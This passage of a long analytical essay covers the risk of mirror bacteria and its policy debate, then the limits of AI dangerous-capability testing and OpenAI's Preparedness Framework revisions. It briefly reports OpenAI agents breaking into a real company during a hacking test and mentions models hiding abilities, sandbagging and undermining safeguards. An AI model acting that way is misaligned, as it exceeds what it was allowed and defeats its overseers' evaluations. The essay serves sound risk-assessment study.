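A vague threat can be easier to bound than a specific one. Undiscovered physics has no threat model, yet it is in one respect the easiest to assess, because the energy argument rules out whole families of bombs in a few lines, including ones nobody has thought of. Grey goo is a more specific threat, but Freitas's reassuring conclusion about it depends on the efficiency of machines that don't exist.

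Self-copying is where the limits are weakest, and engineers are nowhere near building a machine that does it. Living cells already can.

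## Mirror bacteria, a threat recognised before anyone could build it

Bacteria already build copies of themselves from simple chemicals in their surroundings, as Drexler wanted his assemblers to do. They don't cover the planet, because food runs out, viruses kill them, larger microbes eat them, and immune systems destroy those that get inside a body. A mirror bacterium would still need food, but it might escape most of those enemies. Nobody has made one, but biologists can say far more about the danger than anyone can about grey goo, because they can already study many of the molecules a mirror bacterium would contain.

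### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two versions that contain the same atoms, joined in the same order, but are mirror images. This property is called chirality, or handedness. Андреев (2026), in *Слишком опасно. Ученые бьют тревогу из-за новой формы жизни*, compares the two versions to bolts with left-hand and right-hand threads, which look almost the same and are equally strong but don't fit the same nut. The body can respond differently to each version. The heartburn drug omeprazole is a mixture of both, and a drug made from the left-handed version alone works slightly better, according to Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*.

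Living things rely almost entirely on one version of each kind of molecule. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Nobody knows why, and in *Microbial Primer*, an introduction for microbiologists, Cooper and Sweere (2026) see no sign that these versions are better than their mirror images.

A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. It would grow just like the ordinary bacterium it copied if it were alone in a flask with suitable food. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once, so somebody would have to make it.

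### Why natural defences might fail

Living things mostly recognise each other by shape. A receptor on one cell fits a molecule on another as a nut fits a bolt, and nearly all these molecules are handed, meaning that they differ from their mirror images. Cooper and Sweere explain what this could mean for each of a bacterium's enemies.

The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria need the cell to read their genes, which a mirror bacterium couldn't do even if such a virus could attach to it. Single-celled predators might swallow a mirror bacterium but would lack the enzymes to digest it. Handedness can make a large difference to enzymes. In an experiment with pond water, researchers could still detect a piece of mirror DNA after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted about a day.

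An immune response has several stages, and handedness matters at most of them. The first immune cells to respond detect bacteria with receptors for typical bacterial molecules, then activate the wider immune response. Some of these cells also swallow bacteria, cut up their proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells, which help to organise antibody production. Antibodies can in principle attach to mirror molecules. But if the first cells don't detect a mirror bacterium, they may never activate the wider response, and if their enzymes can't cut mirror proteins, they will have no pieces to display.

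Some defences don't depend on handedness. Certain immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres, so they could presumably swallow mirror bacteria too, and they attack what they swallow with chemicals that damage molecules of either handedness. How much protection such defences would give depends on whether one is enough or several have to work together. Suppose, for illustration, that three defences each have an independent 20% chance of working. If any one of them is enough, the chance of protection is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three have to work, it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. Cooper and Sweere say the immune system's interactions are too complex and uncertain for anyone to model the outcome with confidence.

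Rare genetic disorders offer indirect evidence of how dangerous a mirror bacterium might be. One group of patients can't detect many typical bacterial molecules, and another can't display pieces of protein to immune cells. In both groups, at least 40% die despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably get past more defences than either disorder disables. It would lack working versions of the tools that ordinary disease-causing bacteria use to invade and damage tissue, because mirror-image versions would fit the wrong molecules. But bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a mirror bacterium that then multiplied unchecked could kill without any toxin.

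### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) brought this reasoning to a wide audience through the journal *Science*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had 37 co-authors, including immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity specialists. According to Think Global Health, which published an article by two of them, the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. A separate technical report with 24 authors gave the full analysis in 299 pages (Myers, *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*).

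Adamala and colleagues concluded that mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences and could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and infecting a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species. Even one that could live in only a few places might do irreversible harm. The technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, added that losing a few important species could indirectly damage whole ecosystems.

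The group was much more confident about the mechanism than about the outcome. It called its analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probabilities for its conclusions, but said it was deeply concerned that widespread harm was plausible. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, told reporters that the group didn't have enough information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience.

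The authors judged that the ability to make mirror life was at least ten years away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Smith (2025), another co-author, gives the technical report's range as 10 to 30 years in the presentation *Opening remarks*. Researchers put the cost at about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, so the first mirror bacterium would probably come from a government or a very well-funded laboratory.

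Most people who could afford to make a mirror bacterium would have no reason to use it as a weapon, since nobody could aim it or call it back. An accident is easier to imagine. Cooper and Sweere cite a study of roughly 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental, in which human activity exposed people to dangerous pathogens. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, to make an accidental escape less dangerous. But Adamala and colleagues pointed out that people could remove this safeguard or repeat the work without it. The danger from deliberate misuse would therefore grow once the first mirror bacterium had been made, even if the laboratory that made it was careful.

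They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that funders refuse to pay for attempts, and that governments consider controls on a few of the technologies that would bring an attempt close to success. They proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for medicine or research, or on most work with synthetic cells.

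### How the researchers changed their minds

*Science* had published a warning about the danger 32 years earlier. Smith quotes the 1992 letter, which said that ordinary organisms would be unable to attack mirror life and urged anyone hoping to create life to think this through first. In 2010 an article in *Wired* mentioned that mirror life would have no predators or diseases, and that its makers would have to "keep an eye on that".

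Research funders were slow to act on these remarks. The European Union, the United States and China all paid for mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the American money included a 2019 National Science Foundation grant for work towards mirror cells. The aims were respectable, since a mirror cell might help explain why life prefers one handedness and might make mirror molecules for drugs.

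Adamala and Kay had been interested in building mirror cells before they turned against the idea, and other co-authors had held mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Most of the group at first doubted that such organisms could pose a major risk, but changed their minds as they worked through the evidence. Scientists who argue against their own projects have less reason than most to exaggerate, so their judgement is more credible, though it can't replace the missing experiments.

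Scientists had discussed the risks of mirror bacteria informally for decades, but nobody assessed them thoroughly until building the organism began to look possible, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). By 2024, chemists could make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, and other researchers were making progress towards building ordinary cells from non-living parts. The scientists who issued the warning now believe that nobody is actively trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

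### Whether mirror bacteria would find enough food

Critics' most obvious biological objection is that mirror bacteria might starve, because the mirror sugars and amino acids they would prefer are scarce in nature. Cooper and Sweere accept that this scarcity would slow the mirror bacteria's growth and put them at a disadvantage against ordinary bacteria. But some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can live on them. Cooper and Sweere think soil, fresh water and animal tissue contain enough of these nutrients to keep a mirror population growing slowly.

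A bacterial population can grow even if its cells divide slowly, as long as they die more slowly still. In an ordinary population, new cells might add 50% a day while predators, viruses and other causes remove the same amount, so its size stays constant. A mirror population that added only 10% a day but lost 5% would double in about two weeks. If it lost 15%, it would die out. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any natural environment. Cold, drought and competition for food would kill mirror bacteria about as easily as ordinary ones, so they could fail in many places.

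Natural surroundings might also poison mirror bacteria. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a participant at a September 2025 workshop pointed out that the mirror images of some molecules that cells produce are harmful. Cooper and Sweere reply that the limited experiments so far have found such effects only at concentrations higher than those in nature. They agree that the question needs more research, because no one has tested a mixture as complicated as real soil.

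### Doubts about infection and treatment

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the claim about immunity. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* offers some support for his view, reporting that some ordinary bacteria have mirror amino acids in their outer coats and that a vaccine based on one such coat made animals produce antibodies.

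Those antibodies arose by a route that doesn't require immune cells to cut up proteins and display the pieces. The same paper concludes that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but relying on this route alone would probably not be ideal. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which whole mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Both sets of results may be right, in which case the disagreement is about whether a partial response would save an infected animal.

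Perrin also expects several common antibiotics to work, since they don't depend on handedness, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. The group that issued the warning largely agrees about the drugs. Cooper, one of its members, names two existing families that should remain effective. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* found that the rest bind less well to mirror versions of their targets.

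A drug that kills bacteria may still fail to cure a patient, because antibiotics usually reduce an infection only to a level that the immune system can clear. People with almost no immune system can die even when they receive powerful drugs. If mirror bacteria evade immunity as broadly as Cooper and Sweere fear, every patient would be in that position. WHO also thinks it would probably be impossible to develop treatments for every affected species and for the environment.

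Perrin considers mirror life less dangerous than drug-resistant bacteria and viruses that jump from animals to people. That is a reasonable view of the next ten years, because those threats already exist. His arguments about antibiotics and immunity also make it less certain that infected people would die. They are a weaker answer to the concern about crops and wild species, which are too numerous to vaccinate or treat.

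### Too far away to worry about

Cara asked a range of experts how seriously they took the threat. One answered "Not at all", because no one had ever come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, called the step from mirror molecules to a working cell an enormous leap, and said nobody knows whether such a cell would survive outside carefully controlled conditions.

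Adamala and colleagues also think the technology is distant, and they see that as a reason to act now, before people have invested much in it. Sebastian Oehm, another co-author, told BBC Science Focus that if the discussion waits too long, the research will already have happened. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, adds that progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, so more people might be able to attempt it. Estimates of timing remain rough. Cooper and Sweere wrote in October 2026 that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within the next few decades, and that steps in this field that look easy can turn out to be hard, and vice versa.

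The comparison with fission supports discussing a threat early. Szilard tried to persuade physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions when several teams were already competing to publish, and he failed. Scientists who think mirror bacteria are 30 years away give up very little by agreeing not to make them.

### What a ban might cost

Researchers who work with mirror molecules have more to lose. The body breaks these molecules down slowly and often doesn't react to them, so they could make long-lasting drugs. Scientists also hope to use them in sensors and data storage. *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes, asked in the title of a *Nature* commentary whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. Андреев reports that a scientist named Shmakov thinks a total ban would only do harm. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticises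 the discussion so far for concentrating mostly on the dangers.

The people who issued the warning reply that they don't want to stop this research. Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, says mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, and that mirror bacteria are the opposite. He has a commercial interest in that distinction, but others make it too. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sees no practical benefit in mirror life. WHO mentions one possible use, growing mirror molecules in large quantities, but says chemists could probably make enough without the bacteria.

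This makes mirror bacteria an easier case for policy than most dangerous research. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who co-chaired the group behind the warning, has said that nearly everyone agrees creating mirror life is a very bad idea. There is less agreement about the size of the danger, but someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still oppose making the organism because its benefits are so small.

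### From a journal article to the United Nations

Governments and scientific bodies responded quickly. In January 2025, the UK's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts. The government's note of the discussion, *Mirror life*, stresses the difference between single mirror molecules and anything able to copy itself. The US Congressional Research Service published a briefing the same month. Conferences followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September.

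Most of the international statements came later. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, list many of them:

- In September 2025, Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in *Science*.
- In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* counted mirror life among the biological risks it considered when setting its Doomsday Clock.
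- In February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life.
- In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published their brief, which proposes a global forum to define red lines.

WHO published its questions and answers in February 2026 as well. By November, *The Lancet* had included mirror bacteria in an article on the greatest dangers to humanity, alongside obesity, inequality and climate change, according to DocCheck's *In Deckung, Spiegelkeim!* (2026).

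The number of statements makes the scientific case look stronger than it is, because many of them rest on the same analysis. WHO's document, for example, follows the *Science* article closely. Several of the article's authors advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to continue the discussion, and Sweere works for it. The fund asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop. None of this makes the analysis wrong, but an assessor should count these statements as evidence that institutions take the warning seriously, and look elsewhere for independent evidence about the biology.

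The National Academies' workshop brought out more disagreement about whether self-copying mirror cells could threaten natural environments. One participant, Karl Thompson, said significant evidence was lacking. Participants' unanswered questions included how quickly an immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors. The proceedings record individual opinions, which the Academies did not endorse.

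### Where to draw the line

Few people object to a ban on deliberately making a mirror bacterium, but people disagree about how far short of that point research should stop. Oehm argues against setting the limit just before a mirror bacterium is made, since going even slightly past it would put the world at risk. A very early limit would block useful work on drugs.

Much of the argument concerns the ribosome, which assembles proteins in every living cell. WHO reports that some scientists consider a mirror ribosome a red line. At the National Academies' workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be one, while others thought large obstacles might remain even after somebody made one. Supporters of the work say a mirror ribosome would be useful for manufacturing mirror proteins. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, would prefer that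 nobody made one, but he told BBC Science Focus that he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a living organism or a synthetic cell.

Fady would start with a global moratorium on research that explicitly aims to create mirror cells, followed by conferences to settle the harder cases. Other proposals include a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell. Under one version, a company could supply a few genes but nothing resembling a whole genome. Participants at the UK meeting favoured an international agreement to monitor research into self-copying mirror cells, but noted that bad actors could ignore it.

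A rule about intentions would be easy to agree on but hard to enforce, because a laboratory can give another reason for the same work. Limits on physical products are easier to check, but Adamala and colleagues acknowledged that they need regular revision because new methods may make a limit irrelevant. By late 2026 scientists had not settled where to set the limits, and in October *The Economist* was still urging regulators to act before anyone created mirror life.

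### Looking for something nobody has made

Even with a perfect agreement, governments would want to know if somebody had broken it. The experts at the UK meeting warned that existing disease monitoring would miss mirror life because it detects only natural handedness. In October 2026, MacKenzie and colleagues, chemists at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham, proposed what they call the first test for mirror life.

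Their idea uses dyes that glow when they attach to parts of a cell. If a dye attaches to something twisted, such as DNA, the light it gives off can also twist slightly to the left or right. An instrument measures the brightness of the left-twisting light, L, and of the right-twisting light, R, and calculates

g = 2(L − R) / (L + R)

The result is 0 if the two are equal, +2 if all the light twists left and −2 if it all twists right. For example, if L is 51 and R is 49, g is 0.04. Mirror DNA winds in the opposite direction, so the same dye should give a value of the same size with the opposite sign, provided the dye has no handedness of its own.

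Some features of natural life can cause false alarms. Ordinary DNA sometimes twists the other way for a short stretch, and archaea, a large group of microbes, have membranes with the opposite handedness to those of bacteria. MacKenzie and colleagues therefore want to use many dyes at once and raise an alarm only if all the signals match what a mirror organism would produce.

The chemists ran no tests for the paper, as Nield (2026) points out in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. Suitable cameras and microscopes already work in the laboratory, and researchers can try the dyes on ordinary cells and on the naturally reversed form of DNA, so nobody needs to make anything dangerous to develop the method. The chemists think a microscope could pick out a single mirror cell among ordinary ones, which would help an inspector examining a swab from a suspicious laboratory. Finding a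 rare organism in an ocean or a forest is much harder, and muddy water can scramble the light. As with Freitas's heat-detecting satellites, people would still need a way to respond to an alarm, and Cooper and Sweere think that removing mirror bacteria from the wild would be essentially impossible.

### Whether AI shortens the path

The scientists who warn about mirror bacteria have said little about AI. The *Science* article, WHO's document, and Cooper and Sweere's October 2026 primer don't mention it. The closest link is the joint statement by NTI and the Chinese association, which covered both biosecurity and the responsible use of AI in biotechnology. None of these sources estimates how much sooner AI might make mirror life possible.

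The estimate of 10 to 30 years dates from 2024, and AI has become much better at biological research since then. In the extreme case where AI made every part of the work ten times faster, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade, the estimate would shrink to one to three years. But Adamala and colleagues describe creating a mirror bacterium as far more complex than any previous feat of biological engineering, and much of the work has to happen in the laboratory. In Anthropic's enzyme project, AI searched a database in less than a day, and people then did the laboratory work.

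A sensible assessor would therefore treat the 2024 estimate as slightly too reassuring, without claiming to know by how much. The assessor could also watch for signs such as AI that reliably solves the practical problems of building ordinary synthetic cells. Research on those cells is legitimate and mostly public, so progress should be visible.

### Why it took 32 years

The 1992 letter contained the central idea, although there was no mirror organism to test. By the time Adamala and colleagues examined it, they also had evidence from decades of experiments with mirror molecules, from patients with immune disorders and from the history of invasive species. Researchers can also use symmetry to predict how a mirror bacterium would behave in isolation, and to run some experiments in reverse. For example, Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients to learn how well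 mirror bacteria would do on ordinary ones. Such shortcuts are rare for hypothetical weapons, and there would probably be none for a weapon based on an unfamiliar mechanism.

For most of those 32 years, people had foreseen the danger in outline, but nobody had the job of working out the details. Synthetic biologists were best able to judge whether a mirror cell was possible, but they had no special reason to know how immune cells process proteins or what limits bacteria in a lake. The concern grew when specialists in those subjects joined them. Most of the same 38 scientists would apparently have called the risk minor if polled before they began, so expert opinion was a poor guide until the experts had studied the question together.

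Their conclusion could still be wrong. According to the record of the UK meeting, people won't understand many of the risks unless someone creates mirror life. Physicists could settle the hafnium dispute by repeating the disputed experiment at Argonne, but the decisive experiment on mirror bacteria would require making the organisms whose danger is in question. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by studying mirror molecules, and some organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, are offering grants for that work. Until the results arrive, governments have to decide based on an argument. That is reasonable in this case because giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice very little if the argument turned out to be wrong.

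## Whether a threat nobody has specified can be assessed

Once somebody had described mirror bacteria, immunologists could ask which defences would fail, and ecologists could ask what the bacteria would eat. Specialists have no such starting point for an unspecified threat, so it may seem that nobody can assess one.

### The objection, premise by premise

The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

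1. To test whether an AI model is dangerous, testers must give it a task.
2. To choose the task, they need a threat model.
3. An unspecified threat has no threat model.

Therefore testers can't choose a task for an unspecified threat, and none of their results tell them anything about it.

The premise that an unspecified threat has no threat model is true by definition. The premise that assessment requires a task is nearly true. Shevlane and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually also examine a model's inner workings. That might not require a task, but researchers would still have to know what they were looking for.

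The claim that choosing a task requires a threat model holds only for tasks meant to represent a particular threat. Testers can set a chemistry exam or an open research problem with no weapon in mind and still learn something about a model's ability to help develop one. A model that can't do school algebra, for example, won't help anyone discover a new harmful mechanism, whatever the mechanism is. Shevlane and colleagues include "scientific discoveries that unlock novel weapons" in their table of dangerous capabilities without saying what the weapons would be. Testers can also find a danger by accident. OpenAI learned from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, that its agents would break into a real company.

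The objection that unspecified threats can't be assessed is therefore too strong, but general tests are reassuring only for weak models. If a model is bad at science, assessors can set aside a huge range of threats without describing any of them. If it does original research, as the strongest models did in 2026, assessors learn that it has one of the abilities an inventor of weapons would need, but not whether there is a weapon to find. No test result can show that unspecified threats from these models are absent, so a narrower version of the objection still holds.

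### What a reassuring test result assumes

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart name three assumptions a developer makes when it calls an existing model safe because the model could not do the test tasks: that the developer has considered every relevant route to harm, that failure at the test tasks implies failure at the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They argue that the results support conclusions only about the specific tests unless the developer can justify all three.

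To assess misuse, testers need to find only the routes that a malicious person could find with the model's help, not every route that exists. They also have advantages over that person, such as a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse. They lose most of those advantages if attackers steal the model or can download it, and a government with its own weapons scientists may be better at searching than they are.

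A search that finds nearly every route to mass harm may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one that the testers missed. As an invented example, suppose attackers could find 20 routes and testers have an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The testers will find all 20 only about 12% of the time. If their chance rises to 99% per route, they will find all 20 about 82% of the time.

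When the danger comes from the model acting by itself, assessors can no longer rely on the limits of human attackers, because the model may find routes that no person would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has also been trained on genetic data and identifies biological threats that people miss.

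The second paper's main claim is that tests can prove a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one set of hacking problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on the first try and all of them when allowed several tries. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that later models may depend less on such help, though they are unsure. Even for cyberattacks, which had been on its list since 2023, OpenAI could at first say only that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra.

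Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, disagrees about upper bounds. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) points out that testers can add a safety buffer to a score, a cautious estimate of how much better the model might do with better elicitation. This is reasonable when testers know roughly how much elicitation tends to improve scores. For GPT-4 Turbo, though, they would have had to treat a score of 5% as if it were 71%, so almost any success would have counted as a warning. Testers also can't add a buffer for a threat that nobody has described, because they have no score to add it to.

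Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, has the same problem. Some researchers want to use it to make a model show abilities it is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this might work for known kinds of security flaw, but that nobody has examples of an undiscovered kind to train on.

Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already conceded much of this in 2023, when they listed "unknown threat models" among the limitations of testing. They thought the problem would be worst for highly capable models, which might find creative ways to reach their goals. They also listed abilities that researchers don't know a model has, abilities that appear only in larger models, and the danger of trusting test results too much. They concluded that testing is necessary but not sufficient. Barnett and Thiergart also want developers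 to keep testing, but not to present the results as proof of safety.

### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI (2023) tried to account for threats it had not identified in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. OpenAI admitted that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns". Its Preparedness team would follow new research, watch for misuse of OpenAI's models and argue for new categories when needed. The team would report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board, and could ask for a faster decision on a fast-developing severe risk. In the same year, OpenAI invited the public to suggest dangers it had missed.

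Unlike the four tracked categories, "unknown unknowns" had no levels or thresholds. The rules that could block a model's release or further development depended on scores in those four categories, so an unidentified threat could never have delayed a model. OpenAI had promised to look for new dangers and to consider adding any it found to the tracked categories.

The 2025 framework contains no such promise. Two of its five criteria, "plausible" and "measurable", rule out an unspecified threat, and nobody could apply the other three without some description of the harm. OpenAI's research categories can include dangers that lack a good test, but those dangers must still be named.

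OpenAI listed 12 key changes in the framework's change log, including a lower priority for safety drills, but didn't mention unknown unknowns. Some searching for new categories may well continue, since OpenAI says its risk assessments draw on internal research, academics, other companies and the US government. It also promises to review the framework at least once a year. But the framework no longer assigns a particular team to find new categories and report on them every month.

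OpenAI also changed its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, though this drew less notice. In 2023, a model reached the High level if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, even a weak one. OpenAI reasoned that a weak novel threat was an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences might not exist. In 2025, the High level covered only help for novices with known threats, and a novel threat counted only at the Critical level, where it had to be highly dangerous. The old rule was a useful compromise because it specified a field that testers could study without specifying the threat. The practical loss may be small so far, since OpenAI already treats its strongest models as High in biology for other reasons. But assessors have lost a warning that would have come before a highly dangerous threat.

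According to Fortune (2025), some specialists praised the new framework's clearer risk categories and its attention to emerging threats such as models that copy themselves, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns. Stein-Perlman, who criticised much else in the document, was glad to see the old category go because it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it", though the post gives no evidence that OpenAI ignored it. The 2025 framework added two research categories that the first version had not named, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. They may have come out of the search, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

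The rewrite of its safety rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 may not restore the search for unknown categories. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was responding to models that were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, but didn't mention that search.

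### Whether dropping the category was a mistake

The simplest argument for dropping it is that few people can design a good test for biological or cyber weapons, and working on vague worries would take their time away from dangers that everyone agrees are serious. OpenAI said the 2025 version focused more sharply on the risks that matter most.

Accountability is another reason. Anyone can read a system card and see whether OpenAI tested for biological weapons, but outsiders can't tell whether a team looked hard for unknown kinds of weapon. A promise to look that outsiders can't verify could even do harm if it led people to believe wrongly that somebody was looking.

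An open category also invites false alarms. Interest in a hafnium bomb lasted for years because of a claimed effect and the fear that someone else would build one first, even though critics could check the physics. A worry that specifies no mechanism to check would be even harder to dismiss. And if the possibility of an unknown danger were enough to require stronger safeguards, every capable model would need them, so the category wouldn't help anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

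However, a list influences what people notice. Testers write tests for the listed dangers, monitoring systems look for them, and companies hire specialists in them. If a danger comes from some other field, the people who might recognise it probably don't work at those companies. OpenAI's 2025 criteria make this worse. OpenAI will track a danger only after somebody has described it and devised a test for it, and nobody in particular has to do that for a danger on neither of its lists. Mirror bacteria were in a similar position for 32 years.

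Most of the arguments for dropping the category are arguments against letting an undescribed threat trigger safeguards, which the 2023 framework never allowed. They are much weaker as reasons to stop looking for such threats. A small team would take little attention away from other work, and its suggestions would still have to meet the usual criteria before they affected any model. The complaint about accountability is fair, but OpenAI could have answered it by publishing what the team had searched and what it had found. Removing the search looks like a mistake, though a modest one if OpenAI wasn't really carrying it out.

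### The same dispute at the United Nations

Diplomats have argued about a similar question for half a century. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban all new types of weapons of mass destruction in advance. Western governments wanted a separate treaty for each type once somebody had identified it. They argued that a general ban would be too vague to verify, since inspectors wouldn't know what to look for.

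The Soviet Union soon had to offer examples, and its revised draft of 1977 named several possible weapons, including some that would injure people with infrasound (sound too low to hear). Infrasound weapons have never become a serious threat, so at least one of the examples meant to make the open-ended ban more specific was itself imaginary.

Waiting to negotiate a ban until a type of weapon had been identified didn't achieve much either. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which the UN's definition had included since 1948, but negotiators never finished the treaty.

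In a long series of resolutions, the General Assembly has combined the two positions, opposing any new type of weapon but seeking negotiations only on identified ones. The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty on a new type of weapon of mass destruction in that time. That may mean keeping the matter under review is useless, or just that no state has revealed a weapon that needed a treaty.

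The Western argument is a good one against a ban. States that sign a treaty need to know what they have given up, and other states need to be able to catch them cheating. A capability threshold also needs a definition, because testers have to know when a model has crossed it. But people can look for new dangers without first defining them. Western governments could have opposed the Soviet treaty and still paid scientists to search for new types of weapon, just as OpenAI could have kept searching for unknown threats without setting a threshold for them.

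### Four meanings of "assess"

People who disagree about whether anyone can assess an unspecified threat often mean different things by the word. They may be thinking of any of four activities:

| Meaning | What the assessor does | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Tests a model and compares the result with a threshold | A threat model and a task |
| Bound | Argues that the harm or risk can't exceed some level | A limit that applies to a whole group of threats |
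| Estimate | Gives a probability that some threat of this kind will appear | Past cases or informed judgement |
| Audit the search | Checks how thoroughly people have looked for threats | A record of who looked, where and how |

Testers cannot directly measure a threat that nobody has specified. They can measure a model's general research ability as a proxy, but they then need a separate argument about what threat that ability poses.

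The harm from a threat can sometimes be bounded even when nobody has specified the threat. The calculation that a one-tonne weapon without nuclear energy can't match the Hiroshima bomb covers bombs that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart's claim about upper bounds doesn't contradict this, because it concerns what tests can show about a model's abilities, not what a weapon can do. They also leave room for bounding what a model can do, since a developer who can't map every future threat could instead give a robust argument that the next model won't be able to exploit an unanticipated one. That argument would be easy to make for a very weak model and extremely hard for one that does original science. However, any bound covers only the threats that share the relevant limit, and conservation of energy does little to limit a poison or an infection.

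It is also possible to estimate the probability of a threat nobody has specified, because a probability can apply to a group of events without anyone describing each one. Insurers routinely set money aside for accidents that have happened but haven't been reported, based on how many late claims arrived in previous years. Anyone estimating the chance of a new weapon class has only a handful of past cases, and the historical record probably omits both secret weapons and failed projects. The estimate may therefore be very poor, but because of a shortage of data rather than because the threat is unspecified.

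Auditing the search for threats means assessing whoever carries it out. *Declare and Justify* proposes a similar approach, in which regulators would require each developer to publish the assumptions behind its tests, including the assumption that it has considered every relevant threat, and to justify them to outside experts. If the justification were inadequate, development would stop.

Many people would disagree with Barnett and Thiergart about that last step. They say that no developer can yet justify a claim to have covered the threats from future models, and that justifying this claim isn't feasible for models acting by themselves. Their rule, applied strictly, would therefore halt frontier development now. People who think the risk is high enough may welcome a halt, but a regulator who disagrees could still require the disclosure and the expert review, and use the findings to decide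 how much caution a model needs.

Some developers have taken small steps in this direction. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "systematic risk identification". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. AI developers have no equivalent of an aircraft engineer's list of known failures for a model whose abilities may surprise them.

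To check a company's claim that it searches systematically, an outside auditor would need to know which fields the searchers came from, how long they spent, and which ideas they rejected and why. The auditor could also ask a separate team to repeat the search. If the new team found several serious dangers that the first had missed, the first search was inadequate. If it found none, that would be weaker evidence that the first search was adequate, because people with the same training can share a blind spot. For example, physicists in several countries read Fermi's results between 1934 and 1938, and almost all accepted his mistaken explanation.

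Publishing the whole record could be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues warn that test results may demonstrate a new offensive technology, and that sharing them could encourage governments to invest in it. A rival can benefit just from learning that a weapon is possible. Barnett and Thiergart likewise make an exception to publication where it would alert malicious actors to a new threat. Auditors would probably have to read the full record in confidence, while the public version could list who had searched and in which fields, but not what they found.

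## Bounds and probabilities for unlisted threats

Auditors can find out how hard a company has looked for new threats, but not how much danger remains. To put a number on the remaining danger, an assessor needs a bound or an estimate.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

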